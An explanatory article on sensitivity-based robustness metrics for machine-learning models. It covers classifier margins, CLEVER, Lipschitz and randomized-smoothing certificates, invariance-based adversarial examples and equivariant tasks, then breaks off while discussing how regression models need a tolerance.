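# Sensitivity-based robustness metrics beyond image classification

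## What do sensitivity-based robustness metrics measure in an image classifier?

A robustness metric is meant to measure how well a machine-learning model withstands changes to its input. Researchers developed most of these metrics for image classifiers, which assign each picture one label from a fixed list, such as "panda" or "stop sign". Many of the metrics rest on sensitivity, which is how much a model's output changes for a given change in its input. In a classifier, the link between sensitivity and robustness is fairly direct. The label either stays the same or switches, so the natural measure is how much an input can change before the label switches.

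### Scores, boundaries and distances

A classifier receives an image as a list of numbers, one for each colour value of each pixel. The list has 3,072 entries in CIFAR-10, a dataset of small photographs in ten classes, and 150,528 in the usual version of ImageNet, which has 1,000 classes. The network turns this list x into one score per class, f₁(x) to f_K(x), and predicts the class c with the highest score. The softmax function converts the scores into positive numbers that add up to one, pᵢ = exp(fᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(fⱼ), which people usually read as probabilities. Softmax preserves the order of the scores, so it never changes the predicted class.

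The margin is the gap between the predicted class's score and the score of its nearest rival:

m(x) = f_c(x) − max over j ≠ c of f_j(x)

When the margin is zero, two classes tie for the highest score. The inputs where this happens form the decision boundary, and an image that crosses it gets a different label.

In 2013 and 2014, research groups led by Battista Biggio and Christian Szegedy showed that very small, deliberately chosen changes to an image, called perturbations, can push it across a classifier's decision boundary. The altered image is called an adversarial example. Anderson, Gautam and Sojoudi (2022), in *An Overview and Prospective Outlook on Robust Training and Certification*, reproduce the best-known case, a photograph of a panda that a network labels as a gibbon after someone adds noise too faint to see.

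Two norms are standard for measuring how small a perturbation δ is. The L2 norm is its straight-line length, ‖δ‖₂ = √(δ₁² + … + δ_d²). The L-infinity norm is the largest change to any single entry, ‖δ‖∞ = max |δᵢ|. An L-infinity limit of 8/255 allows every colour value in the image to change by up to 8 of its 255 steps. An L2 limit caps the combined change instead, so a perturbation can change a few pixels a lot or many pixels slightly. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019) point out in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing* that a perturbation with an L2 norm of 1.0 could change one pixel by 255 steps, 100 pixels by 25, or 1,000 pixels by 8.

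### Four families of metric

**Smallest perturbation that changes the class.** For a single image this is

r*(x) = min { ‖δ‖ : c(x + δ) ≠ c(x) }

which is the distance from the image to the decision boundary. Computing it exactly is out of reach for large networks. Even checking whether a given radius is free of label changes is NP-complete for common networks, as Brau, Piras and colleagues (2026), in *Lipschitz Thinking*, a tutorial on provably stable networks, point out. In practice researchers run an attack, an algorithm that searches for adversarial examples, and record the size of the smallest one it finds. That size can only overestimate r*(x), because a better attack might find something closer.

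**Accuracy at a fixed perturbation size.** Here the tester picks a size ε in advance and counts the test images that the model labels correctly and keeps labelling correctly under every perturbation up to ε:

Acc(ε) = share of test images with c(x) = y and r*(x) > ε

where y is the true label. Attacks again stand in for "every perturbation". The simplest, the fast gradient sign method, computes the gradient of the model's training loss with respect to the image and moves each entry by ε in the direction that raises the loss. Projected gradient descent (PGD) takes many smaller steps of this kind and pulls the result back inside the limit whenever it strays. If the attack is weak, the reported accuracy is too high.

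Accuracy at a single ε also doesn't show how accuracy declines as perturbations grow. *Evaluating Adversarial Robustness with Expected Viable Performance* (McCoppin, Dawson and colleagues, 2023) therefore plots accuracy against perturbation size and takes the area under the curve only where accuracy stays above a threshold set by the application's needs. In its CIFAR test with a 70% threshold, training against L2 perturbations of 0.5 scored better than training against larger ones. Training against larger perturbations lowered accuracy at small perturbation sizes and raised it only at sizes where accuracy was already below the threshold.

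**Local Lipschitz constant or Jacobian norm.** These measure sensitivity itself. For a score function g and a ball of radius R around x, the local Lipschitz constant is the steepest average slope between any two points in the ball:

L(x, R) = max |g(x′) − g(x″)| / ‖x′ − x″‖

For a differentiable g, the local Lipschitz constant equals the largest gradient norm anywhere in the ball. The gradient norm is L2 for L2 perturbations and L1 (the sum of absolute values) for L-infinity perturbations. The Jacobian is the matrix of derivatives of all the scores with respect to all the inputs, and its norm at x gives the slope at that point. A related metric, based on Fisher information, measures how fast the predicted probabilities, rather than the scores, change. Neither the Lipschitz constant nor the Jacobian norm indicates where the decision boundary lies.

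A **certified radius** r(x) is a proven lower bound on r*(x), the true distance from the input to the decision boundary, so no perturbation smaller than r(x) changes the class. *Fast and Flexible Robustness Certificates for Semantic Segmentation* (2025) lists three main ways to obtain one: formal verification, which analyzes the network's arithmetic directly; randomized smoothing; and building networks with a known Lipschitz constant. The true distance lies between the certified radius and the size of the smallest successful perturbation found by an attack, and these two bounds can be far apart.

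### A linear example

All four families are easy to compute for a linear model with two classes, two inputs, weights (3, 4) and no offset. The model computes the score s(x) = 3x₁ + 4x₂ and predicts class A when the score is positive and class B when it is negative. Because there are only two classes, this score can serve as the margin. At the input (1, 1) the score is 7. The gradient is (3, 4) everywhere and its L2 norm is √(9 + 16) = 5, so the score can fall by at most 5 per unit of distance. The nearest point with a score of zero is therefore 7/5 = 1.4 away.

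Moving a distance of 1.4 from (1, 1) directly against the gradient leads to (0.16, −0.12), where the score is 0.48 − 0.48 = 0. The smallest perturbation therefore has size 1.4, which is also the certified radius. No L2 perturbation of size 1.0 changes the prediction, but some of size 1.5 do. The model's robustness at this point also depends on the norm. Under the L-infinity norm, the distance is 7/(3 + 4) = 1, since subtracting 1 from both inputs gives (0, 0), where the score is also 0.

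Doubling the weights to (6, 8) leaves every prediction as it was, and the boundary does not move.

| At the input (1, 1) | Weights (3, 4) | Weights (6, 8) |
|---|---|---|
| Score (margin) | 7 | 14 |
| Gradient norm of the score | 5 | 10 |
| Softmax probability of class A | 0.99909 | 0.9999992 |
| Gradient norm of that probability | 0.0046 | 0.0000083 |
| L2 distance to the boundary | 1.4 | 1.4 |

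The second model is twice as sensitive when measured by the gradient of the score, but about 550 times less sensitive when measured by the gradient of the probability, because softmax flattens out as the score grows. Neither difference has anything to do with robustness. Raw sensitivity is measured in score units per unit of input, and a network's score units are arbitrary. Dividing the margin by the sensitivity cancels the score units and leaves a distance in input space. This works only because a classifier has a natural point, a tie between classes, at which a change in score starts to matter.

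### CLEVER: the margin divided by an estimated slope

The same argument works for a deep network, with one complication: the slope now varies from place to place. For a rival class j, let g(x) = f_c(x) − f_j(x). If g falls by at most L_j per unit of distance within the ball, then a perturbation must be at least g(x)/L_j long to bring it to zero. Taking the easiest rival gives a lower bound on the distance to the boundary:

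r*(x) ≥ min over j ≠ c of [ f_c(x) − f_j(x) ] / L_j

The bound holds up to the radius R of the ball in which L_j is valid. Weng, Zhang and colleagues (2018), in *Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, turned the bound into a metric called CLEVER. The margin is available from one run of the network, but L_j is the largest gradient norm in a ball with thousands of dimensions, which can't be searched exhaustively, so they estimate it. They draw 1,024 random points from the ball, compute the gradient norm at each, keep the largest, and repeat this 500 times. Extreme value theory, the statistics of maxima, limits the shapes that the distribution of these maxima can take. One of those shapes, the reverse Weibull distribution, has a finite upper end. They fit it to the 500 maxima and use the estimated upper end in place of L_j.

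On a small CIFAR-10 network, the average CLEVER score in L2 was 0.072, while a strong attack by Carlini and Wagner needed perturbations averaging 0.195. On a network for handwritten digits, the figures were 0.721 and 1.500. These averages are in the right order, since CLEVER estimates a lower bound and the attack gives an upper bound. Weng and colleagues also compared the two image by image on three ImageNet networks. With L2 distances, CLEVER exceeded the size of the Carlini–Wagner perturbation, and so was too high to be a lower bound, for at most 4% of images in two networks and up to 25% in the third, Inception-v3.

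The digit results include a worse case, a network with bounded ReLU, a defence that caps the value each unit can pass on. When the attack targeted the least likely class, the average CLEVER score was 3.312, higher than the attack's average perturbation of 2.349. In the untargeted test, the cap raised the network's CLEVER score from 0.721 to 0.833, which suggests that the defence helped, but the perturbation the attack needed fell from 1.500 to 1.337, which suggests that it didn't.

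*Gradient Masking Causes CLEVER to Overestimate Adversarial Perturbation Size* (Goodfellow, 2018) gives a likely explanation. Suppose a staircase function rounds each input to one of 255 levels before it reaches a fragile network. The network behaves almost exactly as before, but the staircase is flat nearly everywhere, so randomly sampled gradients are all zero and CLEVER rates the network as extremely robust. Replacing the vertical steps with very steep ramps makes the function Lipschitz continuous, as the theory requires, but random sampling still almost never hits a ramp. Units that have reached a cap are also flat, which could explain the bounded ReLU result, though no one has shown that it does. Goodfellow concluded that "an estimate of a bound is not a bound". *On Extensions of CLEVER* (Weng, Zhang and colleagues, 2018) handles such input transformations by computing gradients through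 a smooth approximation of them. This helps only if the tester already knows about the transformation, because CLEVER does not detect it.

### Slopes that come with a proof

The alternative is to build the network so that its slope has a known limit. If every layer has a Lipschitz constant of at most 1, so does the whole network, because the constants multiply. For a network whose full vector of scores has L2 Lipschitz constant L, the certified radius is

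r(x) = m(x) / (√2 · L)

The √2 is there because the winning score can fall while a competing score rises. *Lipschitz Continuity in Deep Learning* (2026), a systematic review, treats a margin radius of this type as a standard result.

Brau and colleagues show that the margin alone is not enough to measure robustness. On one CIFAR-10 image, an ordinary ResNet-56 had a margin of 10.2, but the margin fell to zero within a distance of about 0.07. A network with Lipschitz constant 1 had a certified radius of about 0.24 around the same image. Ordinary networks also have Lipschitz constants, but multiplying the layers' constants overestimates the network's constant so much that the resulting certified radius is tiny. Local bounds reduce this problem. In a test in *ECLipsE-Gen-Local* (2025), they gave a mean certified radius 6.14 times the one from the crude global bound. Standard attention layers,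 the core of transformer models, have no finite global Lipschitz constant, and Brau and colleagues know of no transformer with certified radii comparable to those of convolutional networks.

Randomized smoothing gets its proof by changing the classifier. Take any base classifier, add Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ to the image many times over, and let the most frequent label win. Let p_A be the probability of the winning label under the noise and p_B that of the runner-up. Cohen and colleagues proved that the winner cannot change within the L2 radius

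r = (σ/2) · [ Φ⁻¹(p_A) − Φ⁻¹(p_B) ]

where Φ⁻¹ converts a probability into the matching number of standard deviations on a normal curve. In the linear example with σ = 1, noise leaves the label at A with probability Φ(1.4) ≈ 0.919 and flips it with probability 0.081, so the radius is ½ · (1.4 + 1.4) = 1.4, the true distance. Nothing in the proof depends on how the base classifier works, and no larger radius can follow from p_A and p_B alone.

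The smoothing formula also divides a margin by a slope. The margin is the gap between two smoothed probabilities after conversion by Φ⁻¹. Each converted probability changes by at most 1/σ per unit of distance, so the gap changes by at most 2/σ, which is the slope. The tester sets this slope by choosing the noise, so the formula doesn't need the network's unknown Lipschitz constant. A numeric output has no labels to vote on, so smoothing needs some other summary of the noisy runs, such as a median.

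The guarantee applies to the smoothed classifier, not to the network inside it, and certifying an image takes a lot of computation. Nobody can compute p_A exactly, so Cohen and colleagues estimated it from 100,000 noisy copies of each image, accepting a 0.1% chance of a false certificate. Certifying one ImageNet image took 110 seconds. With σ = 0.25, their smoothed classifier labelled 67% of unperturbed images correctly. Its certified accuracy at radius 0.5, the share of images it labelled correctly with a certified radius of at least 0.5, was 49%. At radius 3.0, the best noise level gave a certified accuracy of 12%, and accuracy on unperturbed images fell to 44%.

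### How researchers use and compare the metrics now

Accuracy at a fixed perturbation size has become the standard robustness metric. RobustBench, the main public leaderboard, scores models with AutoAttack, a standard set of four attacks, at limits such as 8/255 in L-infinity for CIFAR-10 and 4/255 for ImageNet. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) compared the clean-image accuracy of all 186 adversarially trained models on RobustBench (models trained on adversarial examples) with that of ordinary models. The most robust CIFAR-10 model classified 93.6% of images correctly when they were clean and 75.28% under attack, while the best ordinary model classified 99.5% of clean images correctly. Compared with ordinary models of the same or similar architecture, the adversarially trained models were on average 3.5 to 17.5 percentage points less accurate on clean images, depending on the dataset and the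 perturbation limit.

The choice of attack still affects these figures. *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization* (2026) tested ImageNet models on the same 1,000 pictures with both 100-step PGD and AutoAttack. One WideResNet scored 48.4% under PGD and 42.4% under AutoAttack, while a small XCiT transformer scored 46.0% and 43.1%. The WideResNet therefore ranks above the XCiT under PGD but below it under AutoAttack, though the AutoAttack gap is seven pictures and could be chance.

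Newer metrics try to avoid attacks because attacks are slow. The Robustness Difference Index, proposed in *RDI* (2025), compares how tightly a network's internal features cluster within each predicted class with how far apart the classes lie. It needs no perturbations and takes about a thirtieth of the time of a PGD evaluation. But *RDI* defends the index by showing that it correlates with attack success, and others who test it do the same. *Auto-ART* (2026) found a rank correlation with AutoAttack of 0.82 (Kendall's tau, where 1 is perfect agreement) across only ten models. That is good enough for a first screening, but it cannot show that the index is right when it disagrees with the attack.

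Certificates avoid that dependence, and current work on them is mostly about reducing computation. *Should We Pay This Much for Robustness?* (Zargarbashi, Akhondzadeh and Bojchevski, 2026) starts from smoothing with 2,000 runs of the network per image, which certified 70% of ImageNet pictures at radius 0.14. Its substitute needs only one run for the certificate and approves 56%. The substitute has no guarantee for each image, only that, averaged over future inputs, at most 5% will be approved even though a perturbation has flipped their label.

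A certifier based on a proved formula can still give wrong results if its software is flawed. Brau and colleagues describe an audit of a well-known Lipschitz certifier in which one demonstration reported 98.42% of a digit test set as certified at a radius where adversarial examples existed. They also warn that a common shortcut for computing a layer's Lipschitz constant approaches the true value from below. Stopping it early makes the constant too small and the radius too large, the same error as in CLEVER, even though the method is supposed to prove its radius.

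A sound certificate guarantees only that a model's prediction stays the same throughout a neighbourhood of an image, even if that prediction is wrong. Benchmarks therefore count an image only when the model also classifies it correctly. They assume that the correct label for the original image is correct everywhere in the neighbourhood, which is usually a safe assumption for photographs and tiny perturbations.

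## When does low sensitivity mean robustness, and when does it mean the model ignores its input?

If the allowed perturbations don't change the correct answer, the model's output shouldn't change either, so lower sensitivity means greater robustness. If they do change the correct answer, an accurate model's output must change too, and low sensitivity may only mean that the model ignores its input.

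### Subtracting the true function

The general case is easiest to see when the output is a single number. Call the model f and the true function t, where t(x) is the correct output for the input x. The model's error is e(x) = f(x) − t(x). When the input moves from x to x + δ, the error changes by

e(x + δ) − e(x) = [f(x + δ) − f(x)] − [t(x + δ) − t(x)]

which is the change in the output minus the change in the correct answer. Write L(g) for the local Lipschitz constant of a function g around x. Then

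|e(x + δ) − e(x)| ≤ L(f − t) · ‖δ‖

So the slope that matters is that of the model minus the true function. A sensitivity metric gives L(f) instead. Where t is constant, subtracting it alters no slopes and L(f − t) equals L(f). Elsewhere the two can agree only by coincidence. The triangle inequality limits how far apart they can be:

|L(f) − L(t)| ≤ L(f − t) ≤ L(f) + L(t)

The left-hand side shows that very low sensitivity is a problem when the model is much flatter than the true function, because its error must then change quickly somewhere nearby.

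Take the true function t(x) = 3x and four models of it, with the input moving from 2 to 2.5:

| Model | Sensitivity L(f) | Size of error at x = 2 | Size of error at x = 2.5 | L(f − t) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3x + 0.1 | 3 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0 |
| 1.5x | 1.5 | 3 | 3.75 | 1.5 |
| 0 | 0 | 6 | 7.5 | 3 |
| −3x | 3 | 12 | 15 | 6 |

Ranking the models from least to most sensitive puts the constant model 0 first, although its error grows with x. The nearly perfect model 3x + 0.1 comes last, tied with −3x, which has the wrong sign. For the model 1.5x, the sensitivity and the slope of the error happen to be equal, at 1.5.

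A small L(f − t) isn't enough for accuracy either. The model 3x + 100 has an error slope of zero and is wrong by 100 everywhere. A bound on the error at the perturbed input therefore has to include the error at the original one:

|e(x + δ)| ≤ |e(x)| + L(f − t) · ‖δ‖

Computing L(f − t) requires knowing how the correct answer changes around x, but a dataset gives correct answers only at its own inputs. L(f) is convenient because it doesn't require correct answers, but for the same reason we can't use it to distinguish the first model in the table from the last.

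Classifiers also need to be sensitive to their input in some places, because the true function is constant within each class but jumps at the border between classes. *Structural Robustness for Deep Learning Architectures* (2019) points out that if two training examples of different classes lie very close together, any network that labels both correctly must have a large Lipschitz constant near them.

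### Three definitions of a successful attack

The same problem appears in the definition of an adversarial example. Diochnos, Mahloujifar and Mahmoody (2018), in *Adversarial Risk and Robustness*, found three definitions in use, which differ in what they compare with the model's output at the perturbed input x′. The definitions were written for classifiers but extend to any measure of error, so they also apply when the true function is 3x. The last two columns of the table below give the largest gap under each definition when x = 2 and the input can move by up to 0.5.

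| Definition | The attack succeeds when | Perfect model, 3x | Constant model, 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prediction change | f(x′) differs from f(x) | 1.5 | 0 |
| Corrupted instance | f(x′) differs from t(x) | 1.5 | 6 |
| Error region | f(x′) differs from t(x′) | 0 | 7.5 |

Sensitivity metrics follow the prediction-change definition, which counts any change in the model's prediction under perturbation as a failure. A constant model therefore gets a perfect score, while an always-correct model loses points whenever a perturbation changes the true label. The corrupted-instance definition compares the prediction on the perturbed input with the original input's true label. This lowers the constant model's score, but the always-correct model still loses points when the label changes. The error-region definition uses the perturbed input's own true label, and it is the only one of the three that gives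 an always-correct model a perfect score.

The prediction-change, corrupted-instance and error-region definitions agree if the model is right on the original input x and the correct answer is the same at x and the perturbed input x′. Diochnos and colleagues call the second condition "truth proximity", and it is enough by itself for the corrupted-instance and error-region definitions to agree.

One study used a simple learning problem to see how much the definitions can differ. Each input is a random string of 100 zeros and ones, and the correct answer is "true" when every position in a hidden set contains a one. The size of a perturbation is the number of bits it flips. The learning algorithm, FIND-S, starts with a rule that requires ones in all 100 positions. For each training example whose correct answer is "true", it drops from the rule the positions where that example has a zero.

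If the hidden set has 20 positions, only about one string in a million is "true", so a training set of 7,232 examples will almost certainly contain none. The algorithm then never drops a position, and the learned rule answers "false" to practically everything, with an average error below 1 in 10,000. Changing its answer takes about 50 flips, because about half of the 100 positions contain zeros, so its robustness is about 50 under the prediction-change and corrupted-instance definitions. But about 10 flips are enough to put ones in all 20 hidden positions, which makes the correct answer "true" while the rule still answers "false". Its error-region robustness is therefore only about 10. The other two definitions give a figure about 40 flips higher because they count the rule as robust even when it ignores a change in the correct answer.

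Diochnos and colleagues recommend the error-region definition as the default and allow that the others may serve as approximations when the truth at x′ is unknown. I don't think that settles every case, 

because the right comparison depends on what the perturbation stands for. Suppose x is a sensor reading. If the true quantity is 2 and a faulty sensor reports 2.5, the correct answer is still 6, and the corrupted-instance definition is the appropriate one. If the quantity itself has risen to 2.5, the correct answer is 7.5, and the error-region definition applies. Peng and Yang (2025), in *Adversarial learning for nonparametric regression*, use the corrupted-instance form for numeric outputs, comparing the prediction at the perturbed input with the true function at the original input. With a faulty sensor, lower sensitivity has a real benefit, since it passes on less of the sensor's error.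 The constant model is still a bad one, because it is wrong by 6 before anything goes wrong with the sensor.

### Why the assumption often holds for photographs

There is evidence that truth proximity is usually a reasonable assumption for image classifiers. In *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness*, Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues (2020) measured how close images of different classes come to each other in four datasets, using the L-infinity distance with colour values scaled to between 0 and 1.

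| Dataset | Usual perturbation limit | Smallest distance between training images of different classes | Smallest distance from a test image to a training image of another class |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST (handwritten digits) | 0.1 | 0.737 | 0.812 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.031 | 0.212 | 0.220 |
| SVHN (house numbers) | 0.031 | 0.094 | 0.110 |
| Restricted ImageNet | 0.005 | 0.180 | 0.224 |

If two images are more than twice the perturbation limit apart, no single image is within the limit of both. Every distance in the table exceeds twice the limit, though SVHN's does so only without three of its 73,257 training images (a duplicate pair with conflicting labels and one very noisy image). Restricted ImageNet, a subset of ImageNet's classes, also had a few duplicates and noisy images.

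Yang and colleagues then proved that such separation makes accuracy and low sensitivity compatible. Suppose different classes are always at least 2r apart, and a classifier scores each class by the distance from the input to the nearest member of that class, divided by r. It predicts the class with the lowest score. An image from class A scores 0 for A and at least 2 for every other class. The scores have a Lipschitz constant of 1/r, so a perturbation smaller than r changes each score by less than 1, and the classifier still predicts A.

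The proof requires classes to be separated everywhere, but the measurements cover only the images in the datasets. Yang and colleagues acknowledge this gap and argue that any very similar images of different classes are too rare to appear in the test sets. Even if a robust classifier exists, it may not be possible to find it. *Intriguing Properties of Robust Classification* (2024) proves that for any dataset size, there are problems where a perfectly robust classifier exists and an accurate one is easy to learn, but it is impossible to learn one that is both accurate and robust from a dataset of that size.

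### Images whose label changes while the prediction doesn't

A classifier can also fail because its output changes too little. *Excessive Invariance Causes Adversarial Vulnerability* (Jacobsen, Behrmann and colleagues, 2018) defined an invariance-based adversarial example as an altered input for which the correct label changes but the model's output stays the same.

To find such inputs, they built an image classifier that can run backwards. It converts an image into an equally long list of numbers, uses 1,000 of them as the ImageNet class scores and ignores the rest. They combined the class scores from one image with the ignored numbers from another and ran the network in reverse. The resulting images looked like the second image, but the network gave them exactly the same 1,000 scores as the first. The network's error rate of 29.5% was close to those of standard networks of the time, so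 the failure wasn't simply due to poor accuracy. A gradient-based search also found images with this problem for ResNet-152, an ordinary network that can't run backwards, though their scores matched only approximately.

Jacobsen and colleagues attribute the failure partly to the usual training loss, which rewards a network for finding enough evidence to predict the label but not for using all the evidence. But they did not limit the size of their alterations, so their results don't show that the constant-label assumption fails within the small neighbourhoods that robustness metrics use.

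Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues added the size limit in *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations* (2020). They used MNIST, the one dataset on which models had become robust to large perturbations. For each digit, their algorithm looked for a similar training image of a different class, trying small rotations and shifts to improve the match, and then moved the digit towards that image as far as the limit allowed. They also altered 50 digits by hand. Forty people labelled the results, and an alteration counted as successful if at least 70% of them agreed on a new label.

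At an L-infinity limit of 0.3, the algorithm changed the human label for 21% of the digits, and manual editing changed it for 26%. At 0.4, the figures were 37% and 88%. Both limits are less than half of 0.812, the smallest distance that Yang and colleagues found between a test digit and a training digit of another class. So the separation between classes in the dataset didn't guarantee that changes within these limits would preserve the label. The altered digits lie in the gaps between classes, where MNIST has no images but people still see a recognizable digit.

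One published MNIST classifier had a certificate proving that at least 87% of its test predictions were correct and would stay the same under any perturbation up to 0.4. Tramèr and colleagues ran it on their 100 automatically altered digits at that limit. Its predictions matched the original labels 96% of the time but the new human labels only 63% of the time. On the hand-edited digits, it agreed with people 12% of the time. The proof is correct, but in many of these cases it guarantees that the model will keep giving an answer that has become wrong.

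Models trained for robustness were worse than an ordinary network at recognizing when an altered image needed a new label. When the alteration changed a small number of pixels (about 26 on average) and people agreed on a new label, the ordinary network chose that label 80% of the time, compared with 27% to 58% for five robust models. Some of those models were designed for other kinds of perturbation, so the comparison isn't a fair test of each defence, but it does show that greater stability can make a model worse at noticing real changes.

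Tramèr and colleagues suggest that a model this stable can still score well on the ordinary test set because clean datasets contain shortcuts that are too robust. In MNIST, for example, the number of bright pixels helps to identify an 8, even after an L-infinity perturbation of 0.4, though it should be a poor guide in handwriting generally. Training on rotated and shifted digits made the models agree with people more often, but those trained against large perturbations still agreed with people less often than the ordinary network did.

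### When the answer should move with the input

In equivariant tasks, transforming the input should change the correct output in a known way, even if the output itself is unknown. For example, if a molecule rotates, the forces on its atoms rotate with it. Classification is sometimes a special case in which the transformation leaves the label unchanged. *Bridging Symmetry and Robustness* (Wang, Uddin and colleagues, 2025) builds rotation and scaling symmetries into image classifiers, but defines robustness as an unchanged prediction and analyzes it with CLEVER. That definition is consistent for a label such as "ship", which stays the same when the picture rotates.

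The usual definition of robustness doesn't work for predicting forces or trajectories. Schuchardt, Scholten and Günnemann (2023) identify two problems with it in *Provable Adversarial Robustness for Group Equivariant Tasks*. The first is that equivalent inputs can look very different. Renumbering the nodes of a network graph can change much of the table that records its connections, so the old and new tables are far apart by an ordinary distance measure, although they describe the same graph. The second is that some large output changes are correct. When a drone turns, the path predicted from its camera footage should turn too, but this counts as a large change under an ordinary output distance, so even the true function isn't robust by the usual definition.

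Their input distance first lines up the two inputs as well as possible:

d̂(x, x′) = min over g of d(x, g·x′)

Here g ranges over the task's symmetries, such as all rotations, and g·x′ is the transformed input. A rotated copy of a molecule is now at distance zero from the original. For graphs, this gives the graph edit distance, which is the fewest connections that must be added or removed to turn one graph into the other, however their nodes are numbered.

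For outputs, they undo the transformation before comparing:

d_out( f(x), g⁻¹·f(g·x′) )

A prediction is robust if this output distance stays within a tolerance, the largest acceptable output change, for every x′ within ε of x and every symmetry g. Undoing the specific transformation applied to the input before comparing outputs catches models that rotate their answers by arbitrary angles. Aligning the outputs to make them as similar as possible would be simpler, but it would miss this error.

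If the true function is 3x, shifting the input by s should shift the output by 3s, so shifts are a symmetry of the task. For the model 3x + 0.1, undoing the shift leaves an output distance of 3|x′ − x| for any s. For the constant model, with x′ = x, the distance is 3|s|, which grows without limit as the shift gets larger. The model that ignores its input therefore fails under the new definition. But the tester has to know that a shift of s should move the output by 3s, which in this example amounts to knowing the slope of the true function. Rotations of molecules are a better case, because the tester can know from physics how a rotation should change the forces without knowing the forces themselves.

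The definition corrects for known symmetries but still treats the correct answer as constant under the remaining small perturbation. In the example, the perfect model 3x therefore has an output distance of up to 3ε, even though its error is zero.

If the model has the same symmetries as the task, the new definition is equivalent to the usual one. For such a model, f(g·x′) = g·f(x′), so undoing g gives f(x′), which is then compared with f(x) as usual. Existing certificates for these models therefore cover more inputs than their developers claimed. For example, a proof that a graph model is robust to a few added or removed connections also covers every renumbering of the resulting graphs' nodes, even though computing the graph edit distance is NP-hard.

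For models without a suitable certificate, Schuchardt and colleagues use randomized smoothing, choosing the noise and the summary of the noisy outputs so that the smoothed model keeps its symmetries. They tested it on three tasks:

- On ModelNet40, a set of 3D objects in 40 classes represented as collections of points, two smoothed classifiers had accuracies above 80%. One of them, DGCNN, had much higher certified accuracy than the other, PointNet. The guarantees hold for any ordering of the points.
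- On MD17, which contains many configurations of eight molecules, the task was to predict the force on each atom. The method summarized the noisy outputs by the centre of the smallest ball that contains at least half of them. For perturbations of up to 2 femtometres, the average guaranteed limit on the change in the forces was 2 to 13 times smaller than the model's average test error.
- On Cora-ML, a graph of linked documents, the task was to classify every node. Making added connections more expensive for the attacker greatly increased the certified robustness at a given budget, while the cost of removing connections made almost no difference. This suggests that added connections do more damage.

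The molecular result gives a useful guarantee for a numeric output, but only for minute perturbations, measured in femtometres. An ångström, roughly the length of a chemical bond, is 100,000 femtometres. Schuchardt and colleagues intend the guarantee mainly for measurement errors and small errors from earlier simulation steps.

The method also depends on choosing the right symmetries. Rotation is harmless when outlining cell nuclei, but it can turn a 6 into a 9. Some models that have a symmetry in theory lose it in practice, for example when software interpolates pixels to rotate an image. In some vision tasks, models without built-in symmetries are more accurate.

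### Does a small enough perturbation rescue the assumption?

When the output is a class, a small enough perturbation limit largely avoids these failures. Unless an image lies exactly on the border between two true classes, there is some distance below which no change alters its correct label. The usual limits for colour photographs also look fairly safe. The examples of meaningful L-infinity changes that Tramèr and colleagues collected from earlier work start at 16/255 for ImageNet and 25/255 for CIFAR-10, compared with standard limits of 4/255 and 8/255.

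The safe distance varies from image to image, though, and a benchmark normally uses one limit for all of them. If the object in a photograph is small, a modest L2 perturbation can replace it. Tramèr and colleagues turned a goldfinch into a pineapple with an L2 perturbation of 19, while random noise of the same size was imperceptible. A limit low enough to exclude the pineapple also excludes much harmless noise. A distance measure that always placed images of the same class closer together than images of different classes would solve this, but they prove that finding one is as hard as solving the classification task, since a classifier could then copy the label of the nearest known example.

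Training for stability has side effects even when the perturbation limit is small. In the MNIST experiments, models trained to withstand perturbations below 0.1 were more vulnerable to invariance-based examples than the ordinary network. Although the training limit was safe, the models were also insensitive to larger perturbations.

For numeric outputs, using smaller perturbations doesn't make raw sensitivity a good measure of robustness. If the true function is 3x, any change in x changes the correct answer. Halving the perturbation also halves the change in the correct answer, so their ratio stays at 3. A constant model, which ignores its input, still has the lowest sensitivity at every scale.

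The reply does work as an approximation if the tester sets a tolerance. For perturbations of size at most r,

|f(x′) − t(x′)| ≤ |f(x′) − t(x)| + L(t) · r

so treating the correct answer as constant underestimates the error by at most L(t) · r. With t(x) = 3x and a tolerance of 0.3, a perturbation limit of 0.01 adds at most 0.03, which may be acceptable. A limit of 0.1 adds up to 0.3, the entire tolerance. Using the approximation therefore requires at least a rough upper bound on how fast the correct answer can change.

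More accurate models need smaller limits on perturbation size. For the model 3x + 0.1, the correct answer changes by less than the model's own error as long as the perturbation is below about 0.033. For 3x + 0.01, the threshold is about 0.0033. Peng and Yang prove a similar general result for smooth true functions, using the corrupted-instance definition. The lowest worst-case error that any learning method can guarantee is, up to constant factors, the error without an attack plus a term that depends on the perturbation size and the smoothness of the true function. Below a critical perturbation size, the attack does not change the order of magnitude of the error. This critical size shrinks towards zero as the training set grows, because the error without an attack falls while the change in the correct answer stays the same. The approximation is weakest where the true function is steep, as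 in long forecasts of chaotic systems, and it is of little use for generators that should produce different outputs for different inputs.

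## What replaces the decision boundary when the output is a number?

A regression model predicts a number, such as an age, a distance or tomorrow's wind power. It has no classes and therefore no decision boundary, but a tolerance can take the boundary's place. Someone has to choose the tolerance, because training doesn't set it the way it sets a classifier's boundaries.

### Why the classifier metrics need a tolerance

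For a classifier, r*(x) is the size of the smallest perturbation that changes the output. For the regression model f(x) = 3x, moving the input by 0.001 changes the output by 0.003, and any smaller nonzero perturbation also changes the output, so r*(x) is zero. r*(x) is also zero wherever any other model's gradient isn't zero, so nearly every regression model would get the same score.

Decision-tree models are an exception because their output is constant between the trees' split thresholds. For them, r*(x) is the distance to the nearest threshold where the output changes, but crossing that threshold might change a predicted house price by only a cent.

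If attack success rate counts any change in a numeric output as a success, random noise succeeds almost every time. Accuracy under attack would require predictions to equal the true values exactly, which numeric predictions almost never do, even without an attack. CLEVER needs a gap between two class scores, and a model with one output has no second score. As Yu, Yu and colleagues (2024) write in *Cauchy-Schwarz Divergence Information Bottleneck for Regression*, "there are no natural margins in regression tasks".

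Without the margin, only the slope remains, which depends on the output's units. Suppose a model estimates the distance to a parked car from a camera image, and its output changes by at most 2 metres per unit of input change. Converting the output to centimetres multiplies the Jacobian norm by 100, although the model is the same.

| | Output in metres | Output in centimetres |
|---|---|---|
| Jacobian norm | 2 | 200 |
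| Largest output change for a perturbation of 0.1 | 0.2 | 20 |
| Tolerance | 0.5 | 50 |
| Tolerance divided by Jacobian norm | 0.25 | 0.25 |

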